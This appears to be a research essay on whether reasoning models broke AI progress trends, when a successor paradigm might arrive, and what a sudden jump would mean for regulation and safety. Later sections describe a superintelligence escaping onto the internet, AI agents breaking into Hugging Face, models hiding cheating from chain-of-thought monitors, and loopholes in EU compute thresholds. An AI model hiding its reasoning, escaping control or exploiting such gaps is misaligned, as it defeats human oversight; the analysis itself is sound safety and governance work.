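Progress beyond 30 minutes should be free of this problem, and it was still fast. In the January 2026 results, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes, a doubling every 113 days. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Even if the error inflated Opus 4.5's horizon by the full quarter and 3.7 Sonnet's not at all, the doubling time would be about 130 days, still well below 196. The scale can therefore explain some of the speed in 2024, but not the faster growth of 2025.

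### The ARC-AGI result

The most dramatic result came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview version of o3 solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles within a fixed budget, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024. François Chollet, who created the test, called the result a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities.

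The earlier rise from zero to 5 percent in four years is a poor baseline for judging o3's gain of 71 points over GPT-4o. AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero for the same reason. At the earlier rate, o3's gain would equal more than 50 years of progress, which would easily meet AI Impacts' threshold. A test can also be too hard to show years of real improvement, then register all of it at once when models become good enough to solve typical problems.

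Other systems had already closed part of the gap. The full o1 had scored about 30 percent. In ARC Prize's 2024 contest, which used a separate set of puzzles, specialised programs had raised the best score from 33 to 55.5 percent within the year. At that pace, they would have needed about 11 more months to reach o3's first score. Chollet's description is fair for general-purpose LLMs, which had hardly been able to do these puzzles, but o3's result was a much smaller advance over the best AI systems of any kind.

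### Which series are still readable

As of late 2026, some of these measures can no longer show a jump. The best models score close to the maximum on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. The time horizon has a similar problem because METR has few tasks that the strongest models fail. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise below that limit. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

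METR published an updated assessment in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

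The capabilities index can still measure progress because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it. In the data up to 1 September 2026, the latest record was 162.5 points, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI's fitted line was at 162.0 on the day of that record, so the steeper trend had lasted 21 months.

A second acceleration may have begun within that period. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most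 of the evidence METR considered most useful.

The public index offers weak evidence that progress has sped up. Its top score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini to October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then to June 2026. Each score is uncertain by around three points, so the difference could be chance, and Epoch AI still describes the trend as a straight line.

### The case for a break and the case for continuity

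Those who see a break in the trend can point to how far the record has pulled ahead of it. If the record had followed Epoch AI's line for ordinary LLMs after September 2024, it would have reached about 144 points by June 2026. It was actually almost 19 points higher, a lead of nearly three years at the old rate. Against a baseline that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rises 8 points a year, the lead was about two years. The initial jump was modest, but the faster progress that followed made the lead much larger. The departure began with a change of method that used little extra training compute, as someone who expects paradigms to matter would predict.

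The case for continuity is that AI progress has long depended on a series of new methods, and reasoning training is the latest. An early 2025 essay from Epoch AI describes reasoning models as part of a longer trend in which AI systems gradually become able to do more tasks. Earlier innovations also made AI more general, but none supplied everything needed to automate the economy. The essay argues that reasoning models would not either, because AI still needed advances in areas such as long-term memory and robotics.

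The essay also calls reasoning models "continuous with prior innovations", referring mainly to how companies divide their compute between development and serving users. Toby Ord had suggested that the models might lead companies to devote far more of it to one or the other. The essay predicts that the two will remain roughly balanced, as they did after earlier innovations. It also forecasts a "huge leap" in mathematical reasoning, so it does not predict smooth progress on every test. It gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems, but predicts that AI that can operate a computer reliably will arrive much later.

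Much of the disagreement is therefore about which measures to use. The case for a break from the earlier trend is weakest for the economy as a whole and for the record task length in late 2024, and strongest for mathematics and for the rate of progress since then.

### Applying the four tests

The best-supported estimates of the initial jump lie between half a year and two years of progress. On the capabilities index, the estimate for o1-mini reaches two years only against the slowest baseline, and there is almost no jump in the time horizon. These estimates are far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, and most are below the two-year jump to which Greenblatt gives a 10 percent chance.

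AI Impacts has said it would expect more discontinuities around general AI if recent AI progress included a jump equal to at least ten years' progress at the earlier rate, on a measure people were already trying to improve. Only the jump on ARC-AGI might qualify here, and it mostly disappears when the baseline includes specialised programs. The reasoning models therefore give AI Impacts little reason to expect more discontinuities than it did before.

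The reasoning models pass the slope test on the capabilities index. Josh You estimated in 2025 that the cheap growth in RL compute would end by the summer of 2026. If that growth had been the only cause of the faster progress, the index should have slowed by then, but its highest score was still on the steeper trend line in June.

It is harder to say how much of the continued fast progress comes from reasoning training. Companies also spent more on compute, and, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI systems were speeding up research by the end of the period. Reasoning models may have contributed indirectly, because they were better at programming and so more useful to researchers. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later acceleration look larger than it was.

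An August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark for which it had scores for both. About 10 percent of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest showed gains of more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models had little or no advantage at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

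Ease of checking explains only part of this pattern. Reasoning models also did better on one test that relies on images. Several of them beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably took more compute to train.

The benchmarks favour reasoning models because most consist of closed questions whose answers a program can check. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2026 rely heavily on mathematics and programming. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. However, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so low ability in a field does not mean slow progress there.

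Results are less favourable on work that is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that, for its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate progress in real work. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-term trend, but real research is closer than self-contained programming tasks to what takeoff forecasts describe.

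The gains were therefore broader than the transatlantic telegraph's advantage for short messages, and they raised an index of many benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown a comparable acceleration in work that requires judgment.

Reasoning models combined mostly familiar methods, so their tenfold gain is a poor guide to the effect of the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. It is a useful precedent for what a new stage of training can add to an LLM, and it shows that a change of method can speed up progress for years without a large initial jump.

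## When another paradigm might arrive and how capable it would be at first

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if LLMs can't reach general intelligence, a new paradigm could arrive about as soon as believers in LLMs expect general AI. He is responding to the many LLM skeptics who conclude that general intelligence must be far off because someone would first have to invent a new paradigm.

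Alexander expects general AI to be a neural network, because the brain is one, and he thinks it will probably use deep learning. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say that AI went wrong after deep learning, with the transformer and the LLM. The missing invention might then be about as big as the transformer (2017), or at most as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

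### Lindy's law

Alexander estimates when another paradigm might arrive by applying Lindy's law to the gap between major advances. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that things which have lasted a certain time tend to last about as long again.

Suppose the last advance came t years ago, the whole gap until the next one is T years, and the present is a random moment within it. The elapsed share t/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than r years whenever this share is below t/(t + r), so

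chance of waiting more than r years = t / (t + r)

This chance is one half when r = t, so the median wait is t. It is three quarters when r = t/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within t/3.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within (years) | 50% chance within (years) | 75% chance within (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
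| Transformer | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |

Alexander uses only the first two rows. He concludes that someone who thinks general AI needs another advance of that size should still give it a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years.

The expected wait depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Amodei's definition, used in the third row, includes reasoning models and gives a median wait of two years. But another advance the size of reasoning models might put AI only half a year to two years ahead of trend at first, so we could infer little from its arrival about when general AI will come.

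The method also uses a single gap and ignores the rest of the record. Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network he dates to 1967, and deep learning in 2010. If deep learning and the transformer are the only advances of the required size since 1967, such advances have come once every 29.5 years on average. At that constant rate, there is a 25 percent chance of another within 8.5 years, rather than within three, and a 50 percent chance within about 20.

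Alexander answers that far more people now work on AI. He thinks fields usually attract enough new researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant as ideas get harder to find, and the AI field has grown unusually fast. He therefore calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound". That seems too strong. Growth is a good reason to expect shorter gaps than in the 1980s, but it can't limit how long people will take to find an algorithm that nobody can yet describe.

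The assumption that the present is a random moment between paradigms is also doubtful. People are asking about the next paradigm during a boom that the last one caused, so we may be unusually early in the gap, and the remaining wait would then be longer than the formula implies. But the next big idea may already have been published. The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better translation system, and it took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, because most of those five years went into scaling up and the large computers now exist.

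People who expect a successor to today's LLMs give similar estimates, which are just as rough. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected human-like AI systems "in the next decade or two" that could copy and merge what they had learned.

### Where a new paradigm would join the curve

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to leave the trend intact. As long as more compute keeps improving LLMs, companies won't risk much on an unproven method. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have, until one of them allows scaling to resume. The new paradigm would most likely start where LLMs stopped and progress at the same rate.

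Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years, and he doubts that developers would sell the early versions. Training would be so cheap that they would not need the revenue, and engineers could make the system much better in the months it would take to prepare a product. The public would therefore see steady progress from LLMs until something far more capable appeared.

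Alexander's account of how companies choose is a good reason to expect the new method to start near the level of LLMs, since a company will not switch to something worse. But it is no reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate, as he also claims. Two precedents fit his claim about the starting level better than his claim about the rate. The transformer's scaling curve was steeper than the LSTM's, and the capabilities index rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for other LLMs.

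Companies also adopted reasoning training while ordinary LLMs were still improving, so they do not always wait for the old method to fail. (Adding a stage of RL to an existing LLM was a much smaller bet than replacing the LLM would be.)

His figure of a few months of confusion depends on a workable proposal already being available. If none is, AI could stall for years. A new method might then take it straight to where the old trend would have been. After a five-year stall, this would not be a discontinuity relative to the old trend, but anyone who had got used to the stall would experience five years of progress at once.

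A new system's test scores could also understate its ability. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes superintelligence as the ability to work things out, not as a store of knowledge. His example is a system that has never come across cryptocurrency but, after a day of study, understands it better than any human expert. An LLM would outscore this system on a cryptocurrency exam given before that day of study.

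How a candidate compares with LLMs at the start therefore depends heavily on whether it keeps what they already know.

### Continual learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most LLMs lack this ability because their parameters stay fixed after training, so nothing explained to a model in one conversation carries over to the next. An LLM with this ability would keep everything it learned in pretraining and start at the frontier of AI capability.

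The simplest substitute is to have the model keep notes and read them at the start of each session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using their notes. It also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese LLM, tends to mention a note placed at the start of its context even when the note is irrelevant to the task.

Other methods change the parameters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that these methods may be closer to working than people commonly assume, and that the path to general AI could be short if they scale. One example is Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra parameters for the LLM, which lets the LLM absorb the document without an ordinary training run.

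No continual learning method yet does everything well. In experiments that present new subjects and changing facts one after another, improving the prompt helps a model adapt quickly, but the model does worse on later tasks. Distillation builds up knowledge steadily but does poorly at replacing outdated facts. RL handles changed facts best, though noisy rewards can mislead it. Compressing the context saves compute without making the model much better at learning new tasks. If developers overcome these weaknesses one at a time, continual learning will look like a continuation of ordinary LLM progress.

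### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Byrnes thinks most of this work is aimed at the wrong problem. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His examples of building knowledge are AlphaZero, which went from random to expert play by changing its own parameters, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. He writes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

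Byrnes illustrates his argument with an Atari game. Suppose a transformer watches another network learn the game by trial and error over a million steps and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play on. Byrnes predicts that the transformer will not keep improving beyond what it saw, whereas the original network could. The original improved because a learning rule changed its parameters millions of times. The transformer's parameters are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary internal activity.

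An ideal imitator that could search all possible programs would find the learning rule itself, but real training searches only the functions a transformer can compute. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them, and a developer who does that is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

He illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from an LLM's training data and then put textbooks on it in the context. He predicts that the LLM could not build on the ideas, because they depend on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices, and the LLM has only a fixed number of layers to work through this chain before it produces its next token. A human student's brain would change over weeks of study, and the same pages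 would begin to make sense.

One commenter replied that a reasoning model can make many passes through its layers, writing down what it has worked out so that the early layers can use that text on the next pass. The commenter added that RL could reward explanations that suit the model's own way of reading. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the unchanged model has to understand from scratch at every token. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought a suitable explanation might exist for a slightly better model. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts.

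A separate reply is that the limit comes from the transformer rather than from imitation. A network with D layers can carry out only about D steps of learning in one pass, however it is trained. A network that carries a large memory from step to step might do better. Byrnes concedes that this could work in principle, but he expects such a network's learning rule to be impossible to train and far too slow to run in practice.

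An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Byrnes suggests ending the recording before the teacher has mastered the game, then checking whether the imitator goes on to beat the best play it saw. One commenter offered a published result as a counterexample but later agreed that its graph did not show an imitator doing this. Another reported that a small network had imitated a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. It was trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning at step 100. The network did go beyond its training data, but following the rule only requires counting payouts, which is much easier than forming new concepts.

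Companies can keep updating a model. It could spend a few months on a job, with its experience kept in a long context, and developers could then add its successful work to the next training run. Byrnes's argument does not rule this out, because the learning would come from the training program. He also believes that a closed group of LLMs could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own parameters, though he says that time will tell.

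### World models, experience and the brain

LeCun proposes a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. His version converts a video into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions inside the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

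Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. Robots using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80 percent of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is much simpler than doing science or running a company.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from experience. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes systems that act over months or years and learn from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of human ratings. One obstacle is that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they face a long series of tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024), from Sutton's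 group, found this problem and also found that resetting a small share of little-used units preserved the networks' ability to learn.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He has said that LLMs generalise much worse than people and that the field needs new research more than further scaling, but he has not explained his method. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, although it had published no technical results by the end of that year. LeCun has also left Meta to start a company, and Silver has left Google DeepMind to do the same. This money will pay for larger experiments, but it shows that investors are confident, not what the methods can do.

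Brain-like AGI has the least to show in measured performance. Its main support is still the brain itself.

None of these published results comes close to LLMs in general intellectual work. Byrnes would expect this even shortly before a successor overtook LLMs, but we would also see it if all these ideas were going to fail. If developers combined a new paradigm with LLMs, as Greenblatt suggests, a world model or an experienced agent could start with an LLM's knowledge of language, which would bring it closer to Alexander's picture.

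### Do LLMs need a successor?

LLM results from 2026 weaken the case for a hard limit. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. But corrections can't explain most of such a large rise.

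FrontierMath problems have known answers, so they do not test whether AI can produce new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says results without such proofs could contain errors.

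If even some of the new results hold up, LLM-based systems are not limited to knowledge that people already have. But Byrnes's more careful claim is about concepts, and a new theorem does not require a new concept. He wrote in March that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not produced useful new ways of framing problems. He also objects to treating Lean-based training as a model of human mathematics, since people made progress for centuries without a program to check their proofs. Mathematicians adopting a definition or method from one of the manuscripts for their own work would be better evidence than the number of manuscripts, which can't settle whether LLMs can produce new concepts.

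The companies' own measures of AI research point in the same direction but are harder to trust. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

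An outside test was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result fits the broader record that AI is strongest where a program can check the answer.

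LLMs might therefore automate a large part of AI research without a new paradigm, even if Byrnes is right about new concepts. High scores in mathematics are weak evidence about whether LLMs could also run a company for years without help.

### Would AI find the successor?

If AI systems do most AI research, they might discover the next paradigm themselves. The new algorithm would then be one more product of research that was already accelerating. Byrnes instead expects LLMs to help with the search as search engines and programming tools do, but not to become independent researchers. He is also unsure he would care if LLMs did find the new paradigm, because his concern is what happens after the switch.

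AI-led research has grown since Byrnes's 2025 essay, which counts against comparing LLMs to ordinary tools. There is also some direct evidence that machines can improve learning algorithms. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues, including Silver, used a program to search for an RL update rule, and the rule it found outperformed human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. But the researchers had fixed the general form of the learning system in advance. Byrnes points out that searches over learning algorithms usually adjust only a few settings, because each candidate has to be trained before anyone can judge it.

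Automated research is also likely to favour improvements that show up quickly on a test. An early version of a new paradigm might do worse than an LLM on every available measure, and an AI system rewarded for better scores would discard it. Companies could instruct their systems to pursue such ideas anyway, but someone would have to decide which failures deserved more compute. There is least evidence of progress in that kind of judgment.

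If AI did speed up research into new paradigms, the next one could arrive much sooner. Suppose it is nine years away at today's pace, which is Alexander's median estimate for an advance like the transformer, and the pace of research doubles every year. Nine years of work would then take just under three. If AI sped up only the improvement of LLMs, the wait would still be nine years, and the new paradigm would have to compete with much better LLMs.

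If AI systems discovered the new paradigm, its start would be less surprising. Systems able to find it would already be doing research at a high level, and their owners would have the data centres to test it on a large scale. Capability could still jump at the switch if the new algorithm were far more efficient than the one those systems used.

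## What a sudden jump would mean for warning, regulation and safety research

The warning people get of a dangerous new kind of AI depends largely on whether anyone uses its weaker versions. Christiano expects companies to sell these versions, researchers to test them, and some to cause harm while still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Regulators have had this kind of warning with LLMs. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to demand access to leading models, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU had fixed that date long before the attack. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered safety, security and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European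 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The staff was small, but regulators could see that something had gone wrong and knew which companies to ask.

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to seem irrelevant until at most two years before superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he doubts that even the developers would use the new systems much in their own work, because they would still be testing and exploring them. He mainly expects a superintelligence to escape onto the internet in a world much like today's. A developer could choose to go slowly only if it had a long lead and kept its work secret, and he thinks this would gain months at best. Secrecy would also rule out public risk assessments and most outside work on alignment, the effort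 to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Even years of notice might not be enough. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up the "free energy", meaning unexploited opportunities for a dangerous AI to gain power, such as badly secured computers. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence would find many opportunities that mediocre systems had missed, even after five years of widespread use. He thinks dividing progress into three or five stages would not help either, because at least one step would be large enough for the newest system to overpower all earlier ones. But he and Christiano disagree about the size of the steps. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, defenders who use the previous one are not far behind.

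The reasoning models were a milder case. Suppose that in September 2024 a government was preparing for a capability 18 points above the old trend line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using Epoch AI's two fitted lines, the time left would have been:

| What happens | Years left |
|---|---|
| Progress continues at 6 points a year | 3.0 |
| A jump of 4.7 points, then 6 points a year | 2.2 |
| No jump, but 14 points a year | 1.3 |
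| A jump of 4.7 points, then 14 points a year | 0.95 |

The faster slope alone removes about twice as much notice as the jump alone.

### Rules based on training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. (A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.)

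The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate compute before training starts. One way is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. A developer who expects to pass the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the Commission can learn about a model before it exists.

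The weakness is that compute measures capability only for a given method. If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of g, a model needs only 10^25/g FLOP to match an older one at the threshold. After a tenfold gain, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for the first reasoning models, that is

10^25 / 10 = 10^24 FLOP

The newer model is as capable as the older one, but the presumption no longer covers it.

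The guidelines count reinforcement learning and other compute that improves a model before release, but this makes little difference when the RL stage is small. If a developer spent 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and added 3.75 percent for RL, the same share DeepSeek added for R1-Zero, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24, still under the threshold. With a tenfold gain, the model would perform like an ordinary one trained with about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

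Under compute thresholds, a developer who distils a larger model into a smaller one does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation among the legal loopholes in these thresholds. Another is inference compute, which a model uses to answer.

### Longer thinking and the official response

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examines that second loophole. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference-time compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

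effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference would perform like one trained with 10^26.8. A 27-fold increase in inference would be enough to match a model at the EU threshold. Ord cites estimates of the exponent from 0.5 to 1, which would put the 10,000-fold case anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. He also notes that many methods of using more inference plateau, so a model as old as GPT-4 might gain little from such an increase.

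Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long thinking. That rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be a bigger change, because a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it.

If AI systems need costly inference to perform well, people could also have more time. When a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would let researchers study them before they transformed the economy. But companies can also have a model think at length to produce careful answers, then train its successor to give those answers directly. Ord warns that a company could then improve its best model a great deal without outsiders knowing.

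Ord wrote that the EU threshold required oversight only once a model was deployed. The Commission's guidelines, published four months later, ask for earlier notice from companies that plan to put a model on the EU market. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A superintelligence that nobody had tried to sell, as in Byrnes's scenario, could therefore appear without triggering these duties. Ord recommends that governments require companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. This rule would not depend on compute or on the paradigm.

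The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks, or designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that, according to an internal note, reviewing the threshold was a priority for the year, while work on systemic-risk criteria had a lower priority. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He wrote that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

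Growing budgets carry more models over the training compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms also make models below it more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators use compute only to select models for closer examination, and that they update the threshold and combine it with other measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps training compute as a first filter but calls for separate rules on inference. Under either approach, regulators would miss a model that the first filter missed unless they had another way to find it.

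### Tens of thousands of developers

Byrnes has a much stronger objection to compute rules. Once people know the new algorithm, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre was and what it was running would help governments only slightly.

The estimates of training compute from earlier in the debate lead to very different results under the EU rule:

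| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 1,000 times less efficient than the brain | 3 × 10^26 | 30 times |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times |
| One human lifetime, by a commenter's estimate | 3 × 10^23 | 3 percent |
| Human-level AI, by Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10^22 | 0.2 percent |

Byrnes's figure is even below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The guidelines make an exception for smaller models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, so the law could still apply, but someone would first have to find out that the model existed.

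If the first powerful versions needed large data centres, as Greenblatt expects, governments would briefly have only a few companies to deal with. If the first version took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute needed to match it would fall below the EU threshold after 3.1 years of threefold yearly efficiency gains, 1.5 years of tenfold gains, or one year of 32-fold gains. Even then, compute rules would only delay small groups' access to the technology. The large companies could still run many more copies than anyone else.

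Governments could try to restrict the research instead. Byrnes considers this hopeless because people do the research by experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He also complains that campaigns against AI focus on LLMs, which lets researchers who want to replace LLMs present themselves as allies. Some of these researchers say their work makes AI more controllable or robust, and he thinks most of them believe it.

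### Safety methods that depend on the paradigm

Reading a model's chain of thought became a useful safety method with reasoning models. A person or a second model can check the text for signs of a plan to cheat or deceive.

Training does not guarantee that a model's written reasoning stays readable or honest. R1-Zero's sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Penalizing long thinking, as Meta did with Muse Spark, lowers computing costs but leaves a monitor less to read. Punishing suspicious reasoning could make the problem worse, because a model can avoid the punishment either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

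A paradigm without written reasoning would remove this evidence. Investigators would have to interpret the system's internal activity, and many of the tools for doing so were developed on transformers. Investigators could still watch what the system did, but they might not notice a harmful plan until it was under way.

The usefulness of testing before release also depends on the paradigm. Most LLMs keep the same parameters after training, so a test result remains informative about the model that customers use. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might not understand something during a test but work it out later. The EU guidelines partly allow for this because they require developers to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life. However, they say that life begins with the "large pre-training run", which a brain-like system might not have.

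Many researchers also hope to use AI to make later AI safe. Byrnes thinks this would fail with systems built on the new paradigm. In his view, by the time these systems could contribute to alignment research, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more trial and error. Alignment would still need new concepts and the ability to foresee unfamiliar problems. He also thinks people might accept bad alignment ideas because an AI presented them impressively.

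This objection doesn't apply in the same way to LLMs, which could work on the safety of a new paradigm before it arrived. Byrnes welcomes such help but expects it to be modest. LLMs have become better at research since he wrote that, but mostly on tasks where a program can check the results, and few alignment ideas can be checked that way.

Some precautions depend much less on how a system learns. Developers can isolate any system from the internet, limit who can access it, and record its actions. It is unclear how well these measures would work against a superintelligence.

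### Preparing for an algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes argues that people should work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the next paradigm still looks irrelevant. If he is right about the two years, there will be no time to start once it looks relevant. He thinks the next paradigm will resemble the brain, which researchers can already study, and he does this work himself.

Safety research on a new paradigm is difficult to do in advance because nobody knows the algorithm. Researchers might spend years on a design that nobody ever builds, with no working system to test their ideas on. Studying how the brain learns could also help someone else build the dangerous system sooner. Work on LLMs gets much quicker feedback, and LLMs are already causing incidents and may not need a successor.

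Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If their work is divided the same way, preparation for anything else is probably neglected. Suppose there are 100 researchers, a one-in-four chance that a new paradigm matters most, and equal benefit from each doubling of effort on whichever problem turns out to matter. The best division is then 25 researchers on the new paradigm and 75 on LLMs. If not knowing what the new paradigm will look like makes each doubling of work on it only a third as useful, its share falls to 10, which is still at least twice what Byrnes's estimate implies. With the same reduction and only a 5 percent chance of a new paradigm, its share would be fewer than two.

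Better computer security and the disclosure rules that Ord recommends would be useful in either case. So would tests of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar subject, rather than how much it already knows. An early brain-like system might do worse than LLMs on every ordinary test, but its speed of learning could show how capable it would soon become.
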